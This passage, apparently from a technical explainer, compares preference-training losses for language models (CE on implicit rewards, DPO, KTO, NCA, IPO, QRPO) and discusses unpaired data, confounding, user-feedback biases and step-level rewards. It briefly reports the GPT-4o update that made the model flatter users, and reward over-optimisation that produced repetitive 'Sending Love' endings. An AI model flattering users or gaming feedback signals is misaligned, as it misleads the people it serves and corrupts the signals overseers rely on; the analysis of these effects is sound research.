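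These results are probably too favourable to apply to the plain CE loss. The ordinary regression in the simulations had a fitted intercept and included age as a variable, so it could correct for most of the difference between matched sets. The plain CE loss has neither an intercept nor a measure of the prompt's difficulty. People of similar age are also nearly interchangeable as controls, but bad answers to different prompts are not.

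### Experiments with the reward shift

Jung and colleagues tested the offset on paired data in two versions of their paper. The 2024 version used Anthropic-HH, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4. The models were StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. The CE loss did worse than DPO without the offset and about as well as DPO with it.

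The 2025 version adds experiments on UltraFeedback and another preference data set, Capybara, using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses and then trained it with each loss, using three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses against the preferred responses in the test set. Plain CE beat the fine-tuned starting model in every case but did worse than DPO. With the offset, the CE loss performed about as well as DPO in most settings. It scored higher than DPO with the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the differences were not statistically significant.

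The gradients suggest why the offset helped. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO tends to make the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fall, as *From r to Q* found. If the same happens under the CE loss, the rewards are mostly negative, and plain CE puts most of its weight on making good responses more likely and little on making bad ones less likely. The offset falls with the average reward, which evens out the weights. Jung and colleagues report that the error term a + b shrank when they added the offset, which fits this account.

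Three seeds are too few to show that the two losses are equally good, and the researchers kept nearly all training settings the same instead of tuning them for each method. Paired data are also an easy test for a loss with no intercept, because every prompt contributes one good and one bad response, so half of each prompt's labels are good regardless of its difficulty.

The 2024 version includes a harder test, in which some kinds of prompt had far more good labels than others. The researchers trained StableLM-2-1.6B on single labelled responses and compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Plain CE won 12.2% of the comparisons, and adding the offset raised this to 13.8%. Also adding distribution matching, which reweights the bad examples so that their prompts resemble those of the good ones, raised the win rate to 16.2%.

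## What do KTO, NCA and other objectives do with the same ratio?

Several other objectives use the same implicit reward r as the CE loss and DPO but change the loss, which changes each example's weight in the gradient. For a loss that depends on a single response's reward, the size of this weight is β times the size of the loss's derivative with respect to r. The weights below omit the factor β, and a positive weight makes a good response more likely. Under the CE loss, a good response has a weight of 1 − σ(r).

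### KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses the same single labelled responses as the CE loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derive it from prospect theory, in which people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. The loss is

good response: λ_D (1 − σ(r − δ))

bad response: λ_U σ(r − δ), where δ = β KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

The constants λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad responses respectively, and both default to 1. With these defaults, KTO's loss is the predicted probability of the wrong label, whereas the CE loss is the negative log of the predicted probability of the right label.

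The reference point δ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. δ acts as an offset, and no gradient is computed through it. If a change to the policy raises the rewards of good responses along with all others, δ rises too and the loss barely improves. Unlike the reward shift in the previous section, δ cannot become negative, so it cannot fall with the rewards when both good and bad responses become less likely.

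KTO's weight on a good response is σ(r − δ)(1 − σ(r − δ)), which is the CE weight multiplied by the predicted probability that the response is good. With δ = 0 and rewards of −2, 0 and 2, the CE weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and the KTO weights are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10. Both losses give little weight to a good response that already has a high reward. But the CE loss gives the most weight to a good response with a very low reward, while KTO gives it very little.

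This helps if the label is wrong. Suppose random errors flip 20% of the labels, at the same rate for good and bad responses. KTO's expected loss is then 0.6 times the loss with correct labels, plus a constant, so for a given δ the errors shrink the gradient without changing its direction. With the CE loss, the same errors lower the best reward for a good response from infinity to log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

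However, KTO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard example, so a correct solution to which the policy assigns a very low probability also gets a low weight, even if it is the most useful example to train on. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest more passes through the data and a smaller β, which keeps rewards closer to zero, where the weights are largest. KTO also has no protection against wrong labels at the start of training, when every reward is zero and every example has the same weight. It can discount a wrong label only after the policy has learned enough from other examples for the reward to contradict it.

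Another drawback of KTO is that the reward no longer measures a probability. If people call a response good 60% of the time, the CE loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.6. KTO's expected loss is 0.6(1 − σ) + 0.4σ, which keeps falling as σ approaches 1. KTO therefore pushes σ toward 1 or 0 depending on which label is more common, regardless of the size of the majority.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage over DPO. They prove that when people disagree about two responses, the optimal DPO policy can still favour the minority's choice. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, and β = 1. The optimal DPO policy gives A a probability of only 0.39, while every KTO update moves the policy towards A. But this compares DPO's end point with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also moves towards A, from 0.3 to 0.39, and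 stops at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the developer trusts the reference model.

### Testing KTO against a log-sigmoid

One of the ablations in *KTO* comes close to a direct comparison with the CE loss. It replaces KTO's sigmoid with a log-sigmoid, which turns the loss into CE with KTO's reference point as the offset. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, this change lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 42.5%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 43.2%. The log-sigmoid version did better on one of the six benchmarks, a multilingual question-answering test.

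The 11-point drop is less decisive than it looks. Raising KTO's own β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its GSM8K score to 45.0%, and doubling λ_D lowered it to 43.0%, so the log-sigmoid version might also improve with different settings. The data also favoured KTO. Every response that lost its comparison was labelled bad, even if it was an acceptable answer, and a loss that tolerates wrong labels should do well on such data. Labels from a mathematics checker contain fewer of these errors, and when Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on checker labels, KTO produced the weakest model.

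The same ablations give clearer support for letting the weights fade at all. When the researchers replaced the sigmoid with the reward itself, which kept every example's weight constant, the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1%.

KTO's results against DPO are mixed. Human judges compared replies from two Mistral 7B models with the replies in a test set. They preferred the model's reply in 72.9% of 214 comparisons when it was trained with KTO, and in 62.1% of another 214 when it was trained with DPO. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, left KTO out of their experiments, partly because it had done worse than DPO on earlier benchmarks.

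### NCA

Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) trains the policy on the task of classifying whether a response came from the reference model or the optimal policy π*. If the two sources are equally likely a priori, the odds that the response came from π* are π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so the correct log-odds are exactly the log-ratio. Unlike the CE loss, this task needs no correction for Z(x).

Nobody can sample from π* before training, so Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, reweight existing responses. If a prompt has K responses with scores s_1, …, s_K, response i counts as a sample from π* with weight w_i and as a sample from the reference model with weight 1/K:

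L_NCA = −Σ_i [ w_i log σ(r_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r_i) ], where w_i = exp(s_i/α) / Σ_j exp(s_j/α)

The temperature α controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. For a pair, as α approaches zero, the better response gets all of the weight w, and the two losses are

L_NCA = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

L_CE = −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

NCA has an extra term that lowers the better response's reward, because that response also counts as a sample from the reference model. The net upward weight on this reward is 1 − 1.5σ(r_w), which is 0.82 at a reward of −2, 0.25 at zero, and negative above log 2 (about 0.69). NCA therefore pushes the better response's reward toward log 2 from either side, whereas the CE loss sets no such target. Neither loss sets a lower limit on the worse response's reward, but NCA pushes it down with half the weight that the CE loss does.

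With K responses, the target reward for each is log(K w_i), so exp(r) averages 1 over the K responses. This target suits a log-ratio reward because, when β = 1, exp(r) is π_θ/π_ref, which also averages 1 over the reference model's samples if the reference model gives nonzero probability to every response the policy can produce. In practice Chen and colleagues scale the log-ratio by β, as DPO does, so the match is only approximate. At β = 0.05, a reward of 0.69 corresponds to a log-ratio of about 14 nats.

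The table compares models trained with NCA and DPO on UltraInteract, a set of paired solutions to reasoning problems. It gives their average scores over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The preferred solutions became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in results. In mathematics the preferred solution is often the only correct one in the data, so lowering its probability is harmful. Most of the 7B model's advantage over DPO comes from two sets of simple word problems. The experiment doesn't show that the extra term is responsible, because it left out the CE loss, which also fits each reward separately.

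Chen and colleagues also derive InfoNCA, an objective for classifying which of K responses came from π*. If one response is good and the others are bad, this is the previous section's conditional logistic regression with one case and several controls, and DPO is the version with two responses.

### Regression to a margin or a score

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which gives the policy a point at which to stop even when the labels are perfectly consistent. Its loss on a pair, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) defines it, is

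L_IPO = ( d − 1/(2τ) )²

where d is the log-ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one, and τ plays the part of β. Multiplying d by τ turns it into a gap between implicit rewards, and the target becomes ½ for any τ. Once the gap exceeds ½, the gradient reverses and narrows it.

A policy can reach the target and still be less likely to write the better response than the worse one. With τ = 0.1, the target is a difference of 5 between the two log-ratios. If the reference model's log-probability is 8 lower for the better response than for the worse one, the trained policy's is still 3 lower.

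IPO also doesn't constrain the probabilities of individual responses outside the training data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses, two of which appear in the training data. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the policy can minimize the loss while moving nearly all of its probability to the third. If the reference model almost never generates the third response, the divergence between the policy and the reference model can be arbitrarily large. DPO has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on the difference between the log-probability ratios of two responses.

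Some data come with a number for each response instead of a label, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The formula for the optimal policy then gives a direct target for the implicit reward:

L = ( R(x, y) − β log Z(x) − r )²

where R is the score. This needs Z(x), and Matrenok and colleagues show how hard that is to estimate. If the scores of the reference model's responses follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. An earlier method, DRO, trains a second model to predict the missing term. Another, REBEL, fits the difference between two rewards to the difference between two scores, so that Z(x) cancels.

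Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) changes the score instead. It replaces R with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, and Z(x) is the integral of exp(t/β) over that range:

Z = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the target reward is 0.23 for a response at the top of the range, −0.27 for one in the middle and −0.77 for one at the bottom. The top response should become about ten times as likely. The average target is −0.27, which is consistent with the limit that the implicit reward cannot average more than zero over the reference model's responses.

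To estimate the quantiles, Matrenok and colleagues generated and scored between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt before training. With a single reference response, the quantile can only be 0 or 1, so it only indicates whether the response scored at least as well as that one sample.

The method loses much of its advantage when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If the reference model is right with probability p, a correct answer has a quantile of 1 and a wrong answer has a quantile of 1 − p. Z then depends on p, as it did with the original rewards, and p differs from prompt to prompt.

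In the QRPO experiments on LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed an average of 20.9% of the tests before training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. On chat, QRPO clearly beat DPO with the Llama model but had little or no lead with Mistral 7B. Poor tuning of DPO is unlikely to explain QRPO's lead, because the experiments included 225 trained models for each method. They did not include the CE loss, PPO or GRPO.

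*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared error for a different purpose, to train reward models for agents that carry out tasks such as online shopping. The environment reports what share of a task the agent completed, and the implicit reward is fitted to this progress rate. In the paper's tests, an explicit reward model picked better attempts than the implicit one. Progress rates are never negative, so fitting them without an offset conflicts with the rule about the average. For example, if the reference model completes half of each task on average, the targets for its own attempts average 0.5.

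The CE loss can use fractional scores, as a squared error can. With a label of 0.6, the CE loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.6. But r is the log-odds under the CE loss and the score itself under a squared error.

### DPO as one of many ratio estimators

Statisticians have several methods for estimating the ratio of two probabilities from samples, and logistic regression is only one of them. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, use this to place DPO in a wider family. Let g = r_w − r_l be the gap between the rewards in a pair, and let R = exp(−g). Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the policy's estimate of the odds that people would prefer the response labelled worse. Training should match R to the true odds, and any smooth, strictly convex function h gives a loss that does so:

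L_h = h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Up to a constant, this is a Bregman divergence, which measures error as the distance between h and one of its tangent lines. One choice of h gives the DPO loss, log(1 + R). Choosing h(R) = (R − 1)² gives R² − 2/R, a least-squares estimator. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every loss in the family has the same optimal policy.

With real data the weights matter. DPO's weight on a pair is R/(1 + R), which never exceeds 1 and shrinks as the gap grows. The least-squares weight is 2R² + 2/R. When the policy ranks a pair wrongly by 2, the least-squares weight is 109 and DPO's is 0.88, so one mislabelled pair could dominate a least-squares batch. When the policy ranks a pair correctly by 2, the least-squares weight is 15 and still rising. If many people compared the same pair and some disagreed, the opposing labels would limit the gap and the policy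 would settle at the right odds. Most data sets have only one comparison per pair, so nothing stops the gap from growing.

Kim and colleagues prefer a version with the weight (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/s, where λ controls how fast the weight grows and s controls its overall size. They report that this version improved on DPO in both win rate and response diversity. The weight still grows on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, but slowly if λ is small.

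Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, extend the family to data that also labels each response as safe or unsafe. They subtract a penalty C from the reward of an unsafe response. In the DPO member of the family, a safe response must then beat an unsafe one by an extra margin of C. A very large C makes training unstable, so they use a moderate value and also edit the data. They swap the preference labels if the more helpful response is the unsafe one, and drop the pair if both are unsafe. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, they favour the growing weights, because DPO's weight levels off at 1 however badly the policy ranks the two.

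KTO does not belong to this family. When people disagree about a response, its loss pushes the prediction towards 0 or 1, so minimizing it does not recover the odds. SimPO and other reference-free objectives do not belong either, because they replace the log-ratio with the response's average log-probability per token.

### Comparison of the weights

In the table, r is the reward of a good response and g is the reward gap between the better and worse responses in a pair. The three weights are for r or g equal to −2, 0 and 2. A negative weight makes the good response less likely or narrows the gap. The IPO row omits a constant factor of 1/τ². Comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons between rows, because a different learning rate can offset a constant factor. The last column assumes consistent labels.

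| Objective | Data | Loss | Weight at −2 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 2 | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | Single good or bad responses | −log σ(r) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Never |
| KTO, with δ = 0 | Single good or bad responses | 1 − σ(r) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Never |
| NCA, better response in a pair | Pairs or several scored responses | −log σ(r) − ½ log σ(−r) | 0.82 | 0.25 | −0.32 | r = 0.69 |
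| QRPO, top response, β = 0.1 | Single scored responses, plus scored reference samples | (r − 0.23)² | 4.46 | 0.46 | −3.54 | r = 0.23 |
| DPO | Pairs | −log σ(g) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Never |
| IPO | Pairs | (g − ½)² | 5 | 1 | −3 | g = 0.5 |
| Least-squares ratio estimator | Pairs | e^(−2g) − 2e^g | 109 | 4 | 15 | Never |

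## What changes when the training data are unpaired?

DPO can learn from a prompt only if the data contain both a good and a bad response to it. When a checker grades solutions that a model has sampled, this depends on luck. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p and writes k independent responses. They are all correct with probability p^k and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

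P( no pair ) = p^k + (1 − p)^k

Some responses go unused even when a pair exists. If seven of eight responses are correct and each can belong to only one pair, six correct ones are left unpaired.

| Accuracy p | Responses k | Chance of no pair | Average share of responses in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 13.3% | 61.8% |
| 0.45 | 8 | 1.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 82.0% | 18.0% |
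| 0.9 | 4 | 65.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 43.0% | 20.0% |

An accuracy of 0.1 gives the same figures as 0.9. In both cases, sampling more responses makes a pair more likely but still leaves about 80% of the responses without a partner, because one kind is scarce. A developer can reuse the scarce responses in several pairs, but then many updates use the same few responses.

The figures in the table are calculated as if every prompt were equally hard. If accuracy is 0.8 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, the average is still 0.45, but with eight samples per prompt, 30% of prompts have no pair instead of 1%. GRPO learns nothing from those prompts either, since all their advantages are zero.

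The CE loss uses every response, but the policy probably learns less from a response without a counterpart. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, the loss lowers their probabilities without indicating what a correct solution looks like, and the freed probability can go to other wrong solutions. The policy has to learn what separates correct solutions from wrong ones from other prompts, for example from an algebraic slip that occurs in many wrong solutions and few correct ones.

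### Training on fewer responses

Yuan and colleagues compared the losses on about 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DPO used pairs of solutions, while the CE loss used every solution. They then measured how often the trained reward picked a correct solution from several candidates.

With only two solutions per problem, DPO was under-trained. The CE loss generally did better on small data sets. Even with one solution per problem, and therefore no pairs, it improved the results of all three models that wrote the candidates.

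Yuan and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness partly to a lack of paired solutions. The Llama model solves about 45% of the problems in MATH, a standard test set. If it was equally accurate on average on the training problems, two solutions per problem would give at most about 16,300 pairs. Those pairs would contain about 33,000 solutions, as many as the CE loss used with one solution per problem, so a shortage of usable solutions may not fully explain DPO's weakness.

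The researchers also found that adding solutions helped more than adding problems, but their comparison favoured extra solutions. They varied the number of problems only fourfold, from 25% to 100% of the set, while they varied the number of solutions per problem eightfold for the CE loss. For DPO, going from two solutions per problem to eight raises the number of pairs nearly sixfold, from 16,300 to about 94,000, if every problem has an accuracy of 0.45.

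### Balancing good and bad responses

The same experiments tested two ways of balancing the labels for the CE loss. One randomly discards solutions from the more common class until the whole data set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The other is stricter and balances them within each problem, which excludes problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over choices from 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Column headings give the model that wrote the candidates.

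| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE, all solutions | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| CE, balanced over the data set | 22.9 | 53.1 | 67.5 | 47.8 |
| CE, balanced within each problem | 22.1 | 54.1 | 70.9 | 49.0 |
| DPO | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 50.4 |

Balancing within each problem removes the link between a problem's difficulty and its labels. The CE loss has no per-prompt intercept to absorb this link. Balancing over the whole data set discards data without removing the link, which may be why it lowered the average.

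The gain from balancing within problems is small and uneven. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on the 70B model's candidates but fell by 1.5 points on Mistral's. The test has 500 problems, so a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two points. If the differences are real, balancing accounts for only 0.6 points of DPO's 2.0-point lead over the CE loss.

### Labels that depend on the prompt

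Pairing also protects against a bias that more data cannot remove. Jung and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that writes well but codes badly, so its good labels come mostly from writing prompts and its bad labels mostly from coding prompts. This is confounding, because the label reflects the kind of task as well as the quality of the response.

Suppose half the prompts ask for writing and half for code, and 80% of the writing responses but only 20% of the coding responses are good. A classifier that looked only at the prompt could lower the average CE loss from 0.69 to 0.50 without learning anything about quality. A policy can lower its training loss in a similar way, by raising the rewards of all the writing responses and lowering those of all the coding responses. Four in five updates on coding prompts make the response less likely, and these updates can also weaken features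 that bad code shares with good code, such as its layout.

DPO avoids this because a change that raises both rewards in a pair equally cancels.

### Reweighting the bad examples

The repair that Jung and colleagues propose, distribution matching, gives more weight to bad examples whose prompts resemble those in the good set. First, a small text-embedding model with 137 million parameters turns each prompt into a vector. A logistic regression on these vectors then estimates c(x), the probability that prompt x came from the good set and not the bad one. Each bad example gets the weight

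w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

and each good example keeps a weight of 1. Training then uses the CE loss with its offset, multiplying the loss on each bad example by w(x).

In the example, 80% of the good set and 20% of the bad set are writing prompts. An accurate classifier gives c = 0.8 for a writing prompt and 0.2 for a coding prompt, so the weights are 4 and 0.25. After weighting, writing prompts make up 0.2 × 4 = 80% of the bad set, the same share as in the good set, so the kind of task no longer predicts the label.

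The formula for w(x) also assumes that the two sets are the same size. If there are three times as many good examples as bad, the classifier's odds are three times too high for every prompt, and the bad examples get three times the intended total weight. Dividing the odds by the ratio of good to bad examples corrects this.

The method treats each labelled response as half of a pair whose other half is missing. It also makes a stronger assumption, that for any given prompt, the pairs behind the good and bad responses come from the same distribution. The underlying pairs in the two sets may therefore differ only in their prompts. This assumption fails if, for example, most bad labels date from an older version of the model, or if the users who give them are stricter than those who give good ones. The classifier's only input is the prompt, so it cannot correct for either problem.

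Reweighting also makes the estimates noisier. With weights of 4 and 0.25, a thousand bad examples are about as informative as 310 equally weighted ones. Most of the weight falls on writing, where the model already does well, and a bad coding response counts for one-sixteenth as much as a bad writing response. If a kind of prompt never occurs in the bad set, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples.

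### Tests of reweighting

Jung and colleagues built training sets from two parts of UltraFeedback, ShareGPT (chat prompts) and FLAN (mostly conventional language tasks). They varied the share of prompts that had both a good and a bad response. The remaining good responses all came from ShareGPT, and the remaining bad ones all came from FLAN. When prompts with both responses made up a quarter of the data, KTO and the CE loss with only an offset left the model worse on FLAN than before training. Adding reweighting to the CE loss left the model better on FLAN than before training.

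The mix of good and bad responses may explain this. At that setting, FLAN has seven bad responses for every good one, so most updates on FLAN prompts lower the probability of a response. An accurate classifier would weight bad FLAN responses by 1/7 and bad ShareGPT responses by 7, making the total weights of good and bad responses equal on each task.

The win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo given earlier come from models trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's own responses in UltraFeedback. A response counted as good if its helpfulness score was 5 and bad otherwise, which left far fewer good labels for FLAN and question-answering prompts than for chat. The win rate was 12.2% for plain CE, 13.8% with the offset, 14.8% with reweighting and 16.2% with both.

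Using both changes together gains 4.0 points, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains of about 1.6 and 2.7 points. The results therefore show no benefit from the combination beyond what each change adds separately, although Jung and colleagues describe it as much better than either change alone. The results have no error bars, and some of the differences are small enough that they could be noise.

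Classifier quality also seems to matter. The full method averages eight logistic regressions trained on different splits of the prompts. Its win rate in the paper's table is 16.16%, compared with 14.60% for a single regression. The paper's text instead gives 25.09% and 21.59%, without explaining the discrepancy. The table's figures are consistent with the other results, and both pairs of figures favour the ensemble.

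Reweighting the bad examples improved results with both base models on all three data sets built this way. Reweighting the good examples to resemble the bad ones was less reliable. It gave the best result on one data set but did worse than no reweighting on another.

KTO did not improve the smaller model on two of the data sets, possibly partly because its learning rate was too low. The experiments used 10^−6 for every method, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10^−6 and found that it usually needs two to ten times DPO's rate.

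### Earlier tests with KTO

Most of the training data that Ethayarajh and colleagues used when they introduced KTO came from comparisons, so they tested whether the method's success depended on hidden pairs. Before training Llama-7B, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good responses, leaving as many as ten bad responses for every good one. To compensate for the imbalance, they gave each good response about 13 times the weight of a bad one. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

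Another experiment used only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. This cut the training data by 72%. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on this smaller set won 63.1% of comparisons with the reference responses, against 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.6 points, so the lead over DPO could be due to chance. The gap was larger on UltraFeedback, where KTO with one response per prompt scored 50.0% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%.

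These experiments show that a loss can do well without using both responses in a pair. They provide little evidence about confounding, because the researchers discarded responses at random. Each label still recorded whether a response had been preferred to another response to the same prompt, so hard prompts supplied as many good labels as easy ones. Feedback from a deployed system doesn't have this built-in balance.

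### Biases in feedback from users

Users react to only a small fraction of responses, and the kind of conversation affects how often they do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied heart-emoji "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or bonding with the AI, and often at the end of a chat. The researchers labelled every message without a reaction as 0 and trained an explicit reward model with binary cross-entropy.

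Han and colleagues repeated positive examples until these made up 10% of the training data. This multiplies the odds of a good label by about 111 for every message, which adds 4.7 to every ideal score. The ranking does not change, and subtracting 4.7 from every score can undo the shift. Differences between kinds of conversation remain, but comparing responses to the same prompts cancels them. Han and colleagues did this by scoring ten chat models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests.

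Biases that depend on the response do not cancel. Users rarely react warmly to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward. Training with the largest weight on Love raised the reaction rate by 28% but lowered scores for helpfulness and safety. Too much optimisation also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

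A thumbs-down is more informative than a missing heart, but thumbs ratings are also biased. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Pairing would not remove this bias, since a user who compares two answers may also prefer the more agreeable one.

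*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a social chat product, uses binary cross-entropy to predict five user signals, including thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. The developers used only those two signals, and only to select training examples. They describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question. Their selection procedure generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. Differences between prompts cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared, but they still affect whether the best response passes the threshold. If a signal model supplies the score, kinds of conversation that attract more thumbs-up reactions will pass more often.

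Copying and sharing provide only good labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy a response only if they are satisfied with it and inclined to copy. Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of factual answers and 70% of casual replies, but they copy 60% of the satisfying factual answers and only 5% of the satisfying casual replies. The overall copy rates are 42% and 3.5%. Training with a CE loss that treats every uncopied response as bad would give the two types rewards about 3.0 apart, even though users are equally satisfied with both.

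The corrected loss labels each uncopied response with the estimated probability that it is satisfactory. In this example, the label is 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.58 = 0.48 for a factual answer and 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.965 = 0.69 for a casual reply. Copied responses keep a label of 1. A second model, trained alongside the reward model, estimates how inclined users are to copy each response.

Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding labels in three preference data sets. The corrected loss gave a higher R² (the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model explains) than treating missing feedback as bad. R² rose from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The advantage on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of satisfied users who gave feedback rose from 10% to 90%.

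Copy data alone cannot separate satisfaction from the inclination to copy. A 42% copy rate could mean that 70% of responses satisfy users and 60% of those are copied, or that 60% satisfy users and 70% of those are copied. The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are right. The feedback was also simulated, and real users sometimes copy a response by mistake or to criticise it.

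Realistic feedback is also hard to simulate with language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models were very bad at giving only occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels when prompted to. The researchers instead labelled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations good and the lowest-scoring sixteenth bad, then trained with KTO.

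### Choosing a loss for the data

DPO is the safer choice when most prompts have both good and bad responses. It needs no offset or reweighting and did better than the CE loss in the mathematics experiments, even when the CE data were balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for pairs with little noise and few cyclic preferences, and KTO for noisier comparisons.

The cross-entropy loss suits data with one graded response per prompt, or with prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. It works best with labels from an answer checker, which can grade every response rather than only those users choose to rate. An offset corrects for the overall share of correct answers, and balancing correct and incorrect responses within each prompt is worth trying if enough prompts have both.

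Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data also need reweighting, provided that each kind of prompt occurs in both sets. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for single labels, especially imbalanced ones, but their evidence comes from imbalances they created at random. If the data are copies and shares, a developer first needs to know how often satisfied users copy or share a response, which they could estimate by surveying a random sample of users. Without that information, neither KTO nor the CE loss can distinguish an unpopular response from one that users liked but didn't copy or share.

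## How well does the fitted ratio judge responses and steps?

A model trained on the log-ratio can judge other models' work. In best-of-N sampling, one model writes N solutions to a problem and the judge picks one. The judge can also give process rewards, which score each step of a solution and so help locate errors.

Process rewards usually require step labels, which are expensive. Math-Shepherd produces them automatically. A language model writes several completions from the end of each step, and the step is labeled according to how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step needs 80 extra completions. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model trained only on whole-response labels already contains step scores.

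### From a response score to step scores

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can be computed for an unfinished response by stopping the sum at token t:

q_t = β Σ_{i≤t} log( π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i) )

Yuan and colleagues interpret q_t as the value of the unfinished solution, meaning the reward it is expected to earn once finished. A step's reward is the change in q_t over that step. Suppose a solution has three steps with log-ratios of 30, −50 and 10. At β = 0.05, the running sum q_t is 1.5 after the first step, −1.0 after the second and −0.5 after the third. The step rewards are therefore 1.5, −2.5 and 0.5, and the second step looks like the mistake.

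Their justification is Proposition 3.1, which relates the running sum to the rewards of all the ways the response could continue:

q_t = β log E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ], with the rest of y sampled from π_ref after the first t tokens

The proof needs only the definition of the reward. Since r is β times the log-ratio, exp(r/β) is the probability ratio π_θ/π_ref for the whole response. This is the ratio for the first t tokens, exp(q_t/β), times the ratio for the continuation z. Averaging over the reference model's continuations gives

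E[ exp(r/β) ] = exp(q_t/β) · Σ_z π_ref(z) · π_θ(z)/π_ref(z) = exp(q_t/β) · Σ_z π_θ(z) = exp(q_t/β)

where both probabilities of z are conditional on the prompt and the first t tokens. The last sum is 1 because it covers every possible continuation. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the proposition. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result by induction, working backwards from the last token.

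### What the proposition does and does not establish

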